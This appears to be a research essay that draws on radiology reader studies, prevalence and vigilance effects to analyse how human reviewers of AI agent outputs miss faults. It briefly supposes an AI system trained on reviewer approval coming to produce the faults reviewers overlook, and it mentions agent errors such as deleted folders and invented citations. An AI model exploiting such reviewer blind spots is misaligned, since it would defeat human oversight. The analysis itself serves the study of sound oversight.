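*Endoleak detection with photon-counting detector CT at various radiation doses* (Huber, Szucs-Farkas and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts. Surgeons treat a bulging aorta by lining it with a stent graft, and an endoleak is blood that seeps past the graft into the bulge. The researchers used a resin model with a real graft at its centre and 36 iodine-containing pellets, 2, 4 or 6 mm across, to represent leaks. They placed the model in water tanks the width of a medium-sized and a large patient and scanned it at four radiation doses.

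Three radiologists, who knew neither the dose nor the number of leaks, marked every leak they suspected. They rated their confidence in each mark from 1 to 3 and the quality of each set of images from 1 to 5. A mark within 5 mm of a real leak counted as a hit. The figures below are averages across the three readers for the standard images.

| Phantom and dose | Noise (HU) | 6 mm leaks found (of 48) | 4 mm leaks found (of 48) | False marks | Confidence | Rated quality |
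|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 100% | 22 | 47 | 33 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Medium, 50% | 27 | 43.7 | 21 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Medium, 25% | 33 | 41 | 11 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Medium, 12.5% | 44 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Large, 100% | 29 | 37 | 2.7 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Large, 50% | 38 | 22.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Large, 25% | 52 | 9 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Large, 12.5% | 71 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

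Halving the dose in the medium phantom caused readers to miss few of the 6 mm leaks but more than a third of the 4 mm ones. They found only about 1% of the 2 mm leaks at any setting.

The larger leaks can remain detectable at higher noise simply because they start further above the reader's cut-off. Suppose a reader marks anything more than two standard deviations brighter than the background. The full-dose hit rates of 98% for 6 mm leaks and 69% for 4 mm leaks then put the average leak about 4 and 2.5 standard deviations above the background, respectively. If the noise rises from 22 to 27 HU and the reader keeps to two of the new, larger standard deviations, the predicted hit rates are 90% and 51%, compared with 91% and 44% for the real readers. If the noise doubles, the predicted rates are 51% and 23%, and the real readers did somewhat worse, with 42% and 13%.

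Judging by their false marks, the readers seem to have demanded a bigger difference in brightness as the images got worse, though not quite in proportion to the noise. If they had kept their starting cut-off in brightness, the share of empty places above it would have risen about sevenfold in the medium phantom as the noise doubled, and about ninefold in the large one. The actual false marks rose about two and a half times in the medium phantom and by half in the large one. This agrees with the laboratory experiments in which people moved their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three readers and a handful of false marks.

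The loss of sensitivity is much clearer. Huber and colleagues calculated the probability that readers rated a real leak above a false mark. For 6 mm leaks in the large phantom, that probability fell from 0.72 at full dose to 0.42 at half dose and 0.32 at a quarter.

### Accuracy that holds and then drops

Readers of chest images lost much less accuracy. Schick, Bast and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated low-dose dark-field radiography for detection of COVID-19 pneumonia*, tested dark-field X-ray images, which record how the lung's tiny air sacs scatter the beam. Inflamed lungs scatter it less. Four radiologists viewed images of 50 people with COVID-19 pneumonia and 39 with healthy lungs, at full dose and at simulated doses of 50%, 25% and 13%, and rated the presence of pneumonia from 1 ("surely not") to 6 ("surely"). The AUC was 0.86 at full dose and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 at the reduced doses.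 Only the AUC at the 13% dose was significantly lower than at full dose.

A simple calculation shows how accuracy can fall so little as the dose drops. Some of the overlap between healthy and diseased images comes from differences between patients, which remain at any dose. Photon noise adds to the overlap. Because variances add, the total spread is √(a² + b²/D), where a is the spread between patients, b is the photon noise at full dose and D is the fraction of the full dose used. If b is a quarter of a, an AUC of 0.86 at full dose becomes 0.85 at half, 0.84 at a quarter and 0.82 at an eighth, which is close to the measured figures. The same formula gives 0.78 at a sixteenth and 0.69 at a sixty-fourth. Noise has little effect on accuracy until it becomes a main source of error. The fit is only an illustration, because the simulation also blurred the images and added stripes, which Schick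 and colleagues say a real reduction in dose would avoid.

The readers' confidence changed before their verdicts did. They rated healthy lungs "surely not" diseased in 69% of readings at full dose, 51% at 25% of the dose, and 41% at 13%. Their ratings of diseased lungs did not change significantly. Schick and colleagues also turned the ratings into plain verdicts, counting 1 to 3 as healthy and 4 to 6 as diseased. These verdicts did not change significantly either, though the change for diseased lungs at the lowest dose came close (p = 0.071).

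There is thus no firm sign that the readers moved the boundary between healthy and diseased. They gave fewer "surely not" ratings, which was appropriate because poorer images justify certainty less often. But if a clinic had investigated everyone whose lungs were not rated "surely not", the poorer images would have raised its false-alarm rate from 31% to 59%.

Finer judgements can also change even when the detection rate stays stable. In *Impact of Simulated Reduced-Dose Chest CT on Diagnosing Pulmonary T1 Tumors* (Peters, Munz and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists read the scans of 210 patients with 250 early lung cancers, at full dose and at simulated doses of 25% and 5%. Neither reader's detection rate changed significantly, but 15% to 20% of the tumours moved to a higher or lower risk category at the reduced doses, which could change how doctors manage the patient. Dose may not explain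 all of these moves, since repeated measurements of the same nodule can differ by around 25%.

### When clutter matters more than noise

Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, 3D-printed nine slices of a patient's neck. Eight contained a faint round lesion, 1 cm across and 30 HU darker than its surroundings, each in a different position. Thirteen radiologists each judged 936 images, taken at six radiation doses from 0.5 to 5.2 milligrays and reconstructed from the raw data by three methods. Filtered back projection is the traditional method. Iterative reconstruction removes noise in repeated steps, and deep learning reconstruction uses a neural network trained to remove it.

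Across all doses, the AUC was 0.67 with filtered back projection, 0.70 with iterative reconstruction and 0.72 with deep learning. When readers also had to locate the lesion correctly to score a hit, the AUCs were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.41. This second set is on a different scale, where guessing scores close to zero instead of 0.5. Still, readers often sensed or guessed that an image contained a lesion but couldn't outline it correctly. Similarly, someone reviewing AI output who rejects a faulty report for the wrong reason would score a hit unless the test also required them to locate the fault.

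Cutting the radiation dose tenfold had surprisingly little effect. The AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.62 with filtered back projection, and was 0.72 at the highest dose and 0.73 at the lowest with deep learning reconstruction. Bellmann and colleagues attribute the small effect to the busy background of muscles, vessels and fat, which hides a faint lesion even in a clean image.

Conzelmann and colleagues, from the same group in Berlin, had tested this idea directly by comparing plain phantoms with anatomical ones. Seven radiologists saw four images at a time and picked the one with the lesion. Because one image always had a lesion, the score measured sensitivity and couldn't be affected by a general reluctance to report lesions. To reach about 90% correct, readers needed a lesion contrast of 9 HU on the plain background and 30 HU among anatomy. With filtered back projection, cutting the dose to a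 quarter lowered accuracy from 84% to 55% on the plain background, but only from 75% to 68% among anatomy. The average for anatomy includes some lesions that were too faint or too obvious for dose to make much difference, so the two drops are only roughly comparable.

Genuine but irrelevant entries in an agent's log are more like the normal anatomy in a scan than like photon noise. If the comparison holds, recording every entry more accurately would not help a reviewer much, because the irrelevant entries would still obscure the relevant ones.

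### Cleaner pictures, similar misses

Denoising software helped in the neck study, but its results on real livers are mixed. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 cancer patients at three radiation doses, using a single injection of contrast dye. Two radiologists looked for 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, which a third radiologist had identified from the standard-dose scans and all the patients' earlier and later imaging.

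The deep learning images had 40% less noise than the iterative ones. Yet readers detected 83% of the lesions with either method at standard dose, and detection did not differ significantly between the methods at lower doses. For lesions of up to 10 mm, detection fell from 79% on standard-dose iterative images to 55% on denoised images at about half the dose and 45% at about a third. Detection of larger lesions changed little. The lower-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the dye had begun to fade, which may explain a small part of the drop.

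False positives didn't rise as hits fell. Readers made 25, 15 and 24 false positives at the three doses with iterative reconstruction, and 21, 18 and 20 with deep learning. When hits fall and false positives stay level, d′ falls and c rises. The same happens when any reviewer raises the cut-off in proportion to the noise, so the rise in c doesn't prove that these readers had become more cautious.

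The two radiologists also agreed more at the lower doses, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.7 compared with about 0.45 at standard dose. Both probably still found the obvious lesions and missed the faint ones. In the chest study, agreement fell instead, from 0.60 to 0.46 on a different measure. Agreement between reviewers is therefore a poor guide to whether their evidence is good enough.

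Other liver studies are more favourable to denoising. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers counted more metastases with the strongest setting, a median of seven per patient instead of five. That reader could have seen the metastases better or could have needed less evidence to count one, although in ten patients both readers found more and a third reader confirmed it. Njølstad and colleagues cite two other comparisons at standard dose. In one, readers found 32 of 33 very small lesions with deep learning and 26 without it. The other showed no difference.

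The record may be mixed partly because software cannot recover photons that never reached the detector. It can remove random grain, but where a faint lesion and a patch of grain look alike in the raw data, it may smooth away both. Raising the contrast can also fail to help. Huber and colleagues also produced images in which iodine looked brighter. In the medium phantom at 12.5% dose, the aorta stood out better from the noise, but the readers found fewer 6 mm leaks (15.7 instead of 20) and made more false marks (21.7 instead of 13). Neither difference was significant alone, but in both phantoms combined, the probability of rating a real 6 mm leak above a false mark fell significantly, from 0.30 to 0.19.

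### Rated quality and actual accuracy

Readers' opinions of an image do not reliably predict how well they will read it. In the endoleak study, rated quality and the number of leaks found fell together within each phantom. But readers gave the same rating, 3.4, to images of the medium phantom at a quarter of the dose and the large phantom at full dose, even though they found 11 of the leaks measuring 4 mm in the medium phantom and fewer than 3 in the large one.

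In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had three radiologists compare standard-dose scans of 51 patients with denoised scans at about a third of the dose. The radiologists rated the denoised scans as better pictures but detected 47 of the 65 smallest lesions on them, compared with 63 on the standard scans. They were also less confident about the lesions in the denoised scans, so in this case confidence was a better warning of missed lesions than the quality rating.

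Radiologists' ratings of image quality can also be too harsh. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, describes a pilot study in which radiologists looked for strokes in head scans taken at falling doses. It reports that their quality ratings declined smoothly, while their detection stayed good before dropping almost in a step. They performed well on some images that they had called unacceptable.

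Aissa, Bölke and colleagues (2018), in *Noise insertion in CT for cocaine body packing*, found the same thing in scans of 27 people whom customs officers suspected of swallowing packets of cocaine. At a simulated 5% of the dose, three readers rated scans "nondiagnostic" 24 times but still identified all eight carriers. False positives appeared at 1%, where two of the readers reported nine and ten carriers. The readers' median confidence was the highest possible at every dose. The sample included only eight carriers, and each had swallowed more than 30 packets, so a reader could miss many packets and still identify the carrier.

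Readers' confidence in their findings also doesn't account for what they missed. In the large endoleak phantom, correct detections of 6 mm leaks fell from 37 at full dose to 9 at quarter dose, while average confidence changed only from 1.7 to 1.6. Readers rated only the marks they had made and were not asked how sure they were that the rest of the image was clear.

### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

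None of these readers reviewed the work of an AI agent, and they knew much more about what they were looking for than reviewers of AI outputs usually do. Bellmann and colleagues told their readers to look for at most one round lesion, 1 cm across, and let them practise on 20 images. Faults in AI work, such as a deleted folder, an invented citation or a subtly wrong formula, have little in common, and the next one may be unlike any the reviewer has seen.

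Reviewing AI outputs is more like noticing findings that a radiologist wasn't looking for, and results on such findings suggest that the reader studies may overstate how well radiologists cope with worse images. The cocaine scans also showed twelve incidental findings, such as a kidney stone and a liver cyst. Two readers found all twelve at 10% of the dose but only six at 5%, even though the readers still identified every carrier at 5%. Radiologists also miss unexpected findings in good images. In an experiment described in the 2016 review, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and only 4 of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules reported it.

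Reader studies also use far more diseased cases than ordinary practice contains. In the neck study, 32 of every 52 images had a lesion, whereas screening mammography finds three or four cancers per thousand women, and people search differently when what they are looking for is rare. The readers could also see that a low-dose image was grainy, which gave them a reason to be less certain, whereas a fluent AI explanation with a missing step may look as clean as a complete one.

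Finally, photon noise affects healthy and diseased tissue alike, and tumours do not become fainter because radiologists miss faint ones. An AI system trained on reviewers' approval, however, could come to produce more of the faults that reviewers overlook. A hit rate measured on last year's faults might then overstate how many of this year's faults reviewers catch, even if the reviewers and the quality of their logs have not changed.

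## Why rare problems are missed more often

If a reviewer flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, the share of flags that are right depends on how common faults are. When 500 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer raises 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 94% of the flags are right. When only ten are faulty, the reviewer raises eight correct flags and about 50 false ones, so 14% are right, even though the reviewer's skill and cut-off are the same. In general, the odds that a flagged output is faulty are the odds before review multiplied by H/F, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 16 here. Even odds therefore become 16 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 6.

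Most people would become reluctant to flag outputs if six out of seven of their flags were wrong. If one output in 100 is faulty and this reviewer, whose d′ is about 2.5, wants half of their flags to be right, they have to raise the cut-off until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.45%. They then catch only 45% of the faults. Accepting an output is almost always the right decision, since even at the original cut-off, 99.8% of the outputs the reviewer accepts are sound.

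### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked, unlike observers in older vigilance studies, who could miss a brief signal through a moment's inattention. In a larger baggage study by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, misses rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2%. False alarms fell, and there was no clear loss of sensitivity.

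Many later experiments had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) to one with targets in about half of the trials. On average, the criterion was stricter for rare targets by 1.80 standard deviations of the participants' scores, which is not the same as a rise of 1.80 in c. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 on the same scale, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.11 to 0.37).

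The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and researchers leave weak ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. In the game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 kinds only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. This matters for AI review because faults are varied. Even if one output in 20 has a fault,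 a particular kind, such as an invented citation or a deleted backup, may turn up once in several thousand.

The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cancers in that work from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

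False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treating each set of readings as one reader's gives a c of 0.16 and a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic, compared with −0.28 and 1.79 in the laboratory. The readers may therefore have lost some sensitivity in the clinic as well, though 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But a needless recall has no consequences in a laboratory, and this alone could make readers quicker to report a cancer. A comparison in which only prevalence differs is hard to arrange. Radiologists would notice at once if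 half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal scans.

### Demanding more and looking less

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that a stricter criterion only partly explains why people miss rare targets. In their multiple-decision model, a person looking at a picture considers one item at a time and decides whether each is a target. If none qualifies, the person eventually gives up and answers "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an item a target, and they also give up sooner.

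Two experiments support the model. In the first, 98% of the pictures contained a target. People became much slower to answer "absent" and made more false alarms, but they did not rush their "present" answers. This suggests that misses do not come simply from giving the usual answer quickly. In the second, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

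People can check less of the material without losing sensitivity. Suppose a log has 20 entries, and at most one is faulty. A reviewer checks 18 of them in random order and flags a faulty entry 90% of the time and a sound one 0.5% of the time. When faults become rare, the reviewer checks only 12 entries and uses a stricter criterion, which lowers the flagging rate to 75% for faulty entries and 0.073% for sound ones. The reviewer is still just as good at telling a faulty entry from a sound one.

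| Change | Faulty logs flagged | Sound logs flagged | d′ calculated for whole logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| Stops sooner | 57% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| Stricter criterion | 68% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Both | 45% | 0.9% | 2.3 |

Stopping sooner lowers d′ because the reviewer sees less evidence. The stricter criterion raises d′ because the usual formula assumes one judgement per log and this reviewer makes many. In this example the two effects cancel out, so a stable d′ doesn't prove that people search as thoroughly for rare targets as for common ones. Encouraging a reviewer to be more suspicious will not help with entries the reviewer never reads.

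### Were the misses only slips of the hand?

Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Someone who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may see the target and press the key anyway. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults search pictures of up to 18 objects for a tool, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures contained one. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

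People who couldn't correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell, compared with 4%, 10% and 10% for people who could. Before corrections, the two groups had missed about the same number, and 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. Reaction times support the same conclusion. People who couldn't correct themselves had been answering faster just before a miss than before a hit, and they slowed down after missing a rare target even though nobody had told them of the mistake.

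Fleck and Mitroff had too little data to conclude firmly that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct themselves. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 targets in the rarest block.

In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with harder searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the effect persisted in those searches even when people could correct their answers or were asked to confirm them. Slips of the hand seem to explain much of the effect in quick, simple searches and less of it in difficult ones.

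Both kinds of search occur in AI review. A developer who approves shell commands every few seconds could easily click "approve" and notice the wrong path a moment later. An undo button would help if the command had only edited text, but it couldn't restore a deleted folder unless the system had kept a copy or delayed the deletion. Someone who spends half an hour reading a long report is unlikely to miss a false claim in it because of a hasty click.

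### Accuracy can stay the same while misses rise

Some studies of radiologists seem to contradict the prevalence effect. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues varied the share of diseased cases in a laboratory and found no significant effect on the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy that stays the same when readers only change how much evidence they need before calling a case diseased. Fleck and Mitroff cited this result as evidence that rarity is not what makes radiologists miss disease. But when Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found, as Evans and colleagues report, that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift in criterion. The 2003 result is therefore good evidence that rarity did not make those readers less able to recognise disease, but they might still have missed more of it in practice.

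In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion also shifted considerably more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They argue that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms an "absent" answer, and people come to expect that answer. Feedback summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all the data on them came from a single publication.

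Without feedback, the effect can shrink or even reverse. Two recent experiments, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells, found a clear shift towards strictness only when people received feedback. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people sorting single items into categories widened a category as examples of it became rarer. As threatening faces became rarer, for instance, people began to call faces threatening that they had earlier accepted as harmless. Some of the same researchers later showed that feedback turns this widening back into the usual strictness.

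This makes it hard to predict what reviewers of AI outputs will do, because they seldom find out whether they were right. Searching a log for a bad step resembles visual search, in which the effect often persists without feedback, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's participants. Judging whether a reply is rude or misleading is closer to sorting faces, so a reviewer who sees fewer and fewer bad replies might start to flag mild ones. The same drop in the fault rate could therefore make a team stricter about one kind of fault and more lenient about another.

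### When a stricter cut-off is reasonable

Demanding more evidence for rare events is usually sensible. Evans and colleagues give the example that a person should be slow to report a flying saucer, but they doubt that the same habit serves patients well in cancer screening. The answer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and their figures allow a rough calculation.

The radiologists in the clinic had a c of 0.16 and a d′ of 1.37, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio threshold of about 1.24. If 1% of scans show cancer, that threshold is best for someone who thinks missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. At the hospital's usual rate of 0.3%, it is best for someone who puts the ratio at about 270. The radiologists flagged too few scans for anyone who puts the ratio higher, and too many for anyone who puts it lower.

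The same calculation for the laboratory gives a ratio of only 1.7. If the radiologists had kept the same values and adjusted fully to the laboratory's 50% prevalence, they would have flagged almost every scan. Their cut-off moved in the right direction but much less than full adjustment would have required, as in the older experiments on base rates and payoffs. The laboratory's lower miss rate is therefore not a standard the clinic ought to match.

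Giving up early can also be reasonable. Reading a log for another minute is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs a minute of work. Suppose one log in 100 still has a fault, and another minute of reading would find that fault one time in ten. The extra minute would then catch a fault in one log in 1,000, so missing a fault has to do more harm than losing 1,000 minutes of work. A typo in a comment does far less harm than that, but a leaked customer database could easily do more.

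The shift is harder to defend when the reviewer's idea of the base rate is out of date. A developer might approve 2,000 harmless commands from an agent working on a website, then give the same agent access to the payroll system. The earlier record is weak evidence of how often the agent will err there or how much harm an error would do, but the developer may keep approving commands out of habit.

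### Attempts to undo the effect

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets more often. The 2007 baggage study tested seven, including slowing responses, pairing searchers and adding more frequent targets of other kinds. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews those attempts and reports that only one improved detection of rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms.

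This remedy was a series of short bursts in which targets were common. In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, participants first practised on 300 pictures, half of them with a target. They then searched 1,000 pictures at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 pictures in which half had a target and every answer received feedback. Their miss rate was no higher for rare targets than for common ones, but false alarms rose too, so d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope, and of airport screeners found that a burst lowered the criterion and also raised d′. However, the benefit fades within a few dozen trials.

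Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by keeping targets common throughout. They started from the practice in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The participants were volunteers looking for a faint letter T, and they knew that the extra images had been added and why.

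The volunteers still changed their behaviour. They spent an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "absent", up from 13.5. The odds were about 11 to 1 that the criterion was lower than under double reading and 9 to 1 that the hit rate was higher, but only about 3 to 1 that sensitivity was higher. A second experiment with blurry discs in place of letters also produced more hits and more false alarms. Chen and Howe, who had expected better sensitivity for the same amount of work, concluded that the method was not worth trying in a clinic. An organisation that only wanted a lower criterion could read the results more favourably.

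Telling people that they are doing badly has a similar effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They then missed fewer cancers than people without feedback but made more false alarms, and d′ did not differ significantly. Participants who read that they were doing slightly better than average behaved like those without feedback. In a second experiment, people who received false feedback about both kinds of error made more false alarms but did not miss fewer cancers.

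An employer would struggle to keep up such a deception for long, but honest appeals may work too. In the same series of experiments, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the task's medical importance. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people looking for letters but not those looking for cancers, perhaps because the cancer group already had a reason to try. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying more for rare targets also reduces the effect, although prevalence still mattered more than reward.

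*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a more unusual remedy in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Participants picked the item most similar to a target in every picture, including pictures without one, instead of saying whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and required no training. One reason may be that participants could not get into the habit of answering "absent". A reviewer of an agent's log could name its most suspicious step every time and only then decide whether to flag it. The reviewer would still need a cut-off for flagging, so the gain might be smaller than in the experiments.

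Most of these remedies increase both hits and false alarms, and the number of extra false alarms for each extra hit depends on the base rate. The reviewer at the start of this section could go from 45% hits and 0.45% false alarms back to 80% and 5%. With ten faults in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch 3.5 more faults and raise 45 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra fault caught. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. With one fault in 1,000, a miss would have to be about 130 times as bad.

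### As an AI makes fewer mistakes

If the prevalence effect carries over to AI review, people will catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as the AI improves. Suppose an update cuts the share of faulty outputs from 10% to 1%, and the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. In every 1,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 20 faulty ones before the update and four after it, so fewer faults would get through even though reviewers had become less effective. The number of missed faults would rise only if the miss rate grew more than tenfold, which is impossible from a starting point of 20%.

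The greater danger is what people infer from an old test. A company whose reviewers caught 80% of faults when one output in ten was faulty might assume that they still catch 80% after the update. It might then give the AI riskier work because a person checks everything. If each miss in that work is ten times as harmful, the four remaining misses do twice as much harm as the original 20.

The experiments behind this prediction used pictures, and none of them varied how often an AI was wrong. Benk and Miller's simulated AI was right 70% of the time throughout. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to put the same faulty outputs in streams with different shares of sound work and compare reviewers' hits and false alarms. Comparing reviewers of a weak AI with reviewers of a strong one would not be enough, because the strong AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder to see. Researchers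 would also have to control feedback and what they told reviewers about the AI's reliability, since Caruso and colleagues trace much of the prevalence effect to what people expect to find.

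## Repeated approvals and long sessions

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline over time the vigilance decrement. In practice, it is hard to separate from the prevalence effect, which depends on how rare targets are, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for an hour may be tired and has also learned that faults are rare.

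### Why hits fall during a session

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty outputs in the morning and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate), but by the afternoon catches only 60% of faulty outputs. There are three possible explanations, each of which predicts a different afternoon false-alarm rate: the reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, may be demanding more evidence before flagging, or may be approving some outputs without reading them.

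| What changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (morning) | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 60% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| A quarter of outputs approved unread | 60% | 3.8% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the reviewer judges three quarters of the outputs exactly as well as in the morning and has stopped reading the rest. The formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c, which is easy to misread as a change in both skill and standards. Rest or clearer evidence might restore sensitivity, and a reminder of the consequences of a miss might lower the criterion, but someone who has stopped reading probably needs fewer outputs to review.

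### Radiologists over a reading session

*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) looked for such changes in six earlier radiology studies, combined into five datasets of 8 to 22 readers each. The table shows how hits and false alarms changed, in percentage points, between the start and end of a session.

| Cases in a session | Hits | False alarms | Time per case |
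|---|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15 | −8 | −16% |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) | −23% |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | −27 | −18% |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 (not significant) | No data |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | −3 (not significant) | −9% |

In the shortest sessions, readers improved on both measures, perhaps because they were warming up. In the chest X-ray sessions, hits and false alarms both fell, which is what a stricter criterion would produce. In the CT sessions, hits fell by 41 points but false alarms fell by only 3. A stricter criterion explains this less well, because it should have reduced false alarms far more unless they were almost zero to begin with. Among the first 25 scans of a session, readers gave the lowest possible score to 10% of those with a nodule, compared with 41% among the last 25. The scans scrolled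 past at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a difficult one.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against applying these figures directly to hospitals. The original studies used case sets enriched with abnormal cases, which made up 41% to 76% of the total. Both the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect should be stronger when disease is rare, which would make the decline worse in a clinic. But if readers were only adjusting to an unusual set of test cases, the decline might not occur in a clinic. None of the six studies was designed to measure change over a session, and the analysis did not correct for testing many possible effects.

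A much larger study of real screening, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no vigilance decrement. It used records of 360 experts in England reading mammograms from over a million women. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break, but their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer (d′) stayed about the same, while their threshold for recall (c) rose. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, two experts had read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders. Both became faster and recalled fewer women as the session went on, so the change didn't come from easier cases later in the session.

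The stricter criterion did little harm here because it mostly removed false positives. But in an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false positives fell by 19%. Readers in the two countries may have shifted their criteria in the same way but from different points on the ROC curve.

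Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the wartime pattern may not have appeared in mammography because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas a radar blip disappears, and because the experts were free to choose their breaks and motivated to find disease. They also cite a study of 22 baggage screeners in which a decline developed only when the workload was high. A coding agent's request also waits for an answer, but it often arrives while the developer is busy with something else, and the agent's work stops until the developer replies. The mammography result may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how developers review these requests.

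### One dangerous command among many

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual mode the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network connections in advance. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives as a reason for building it "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

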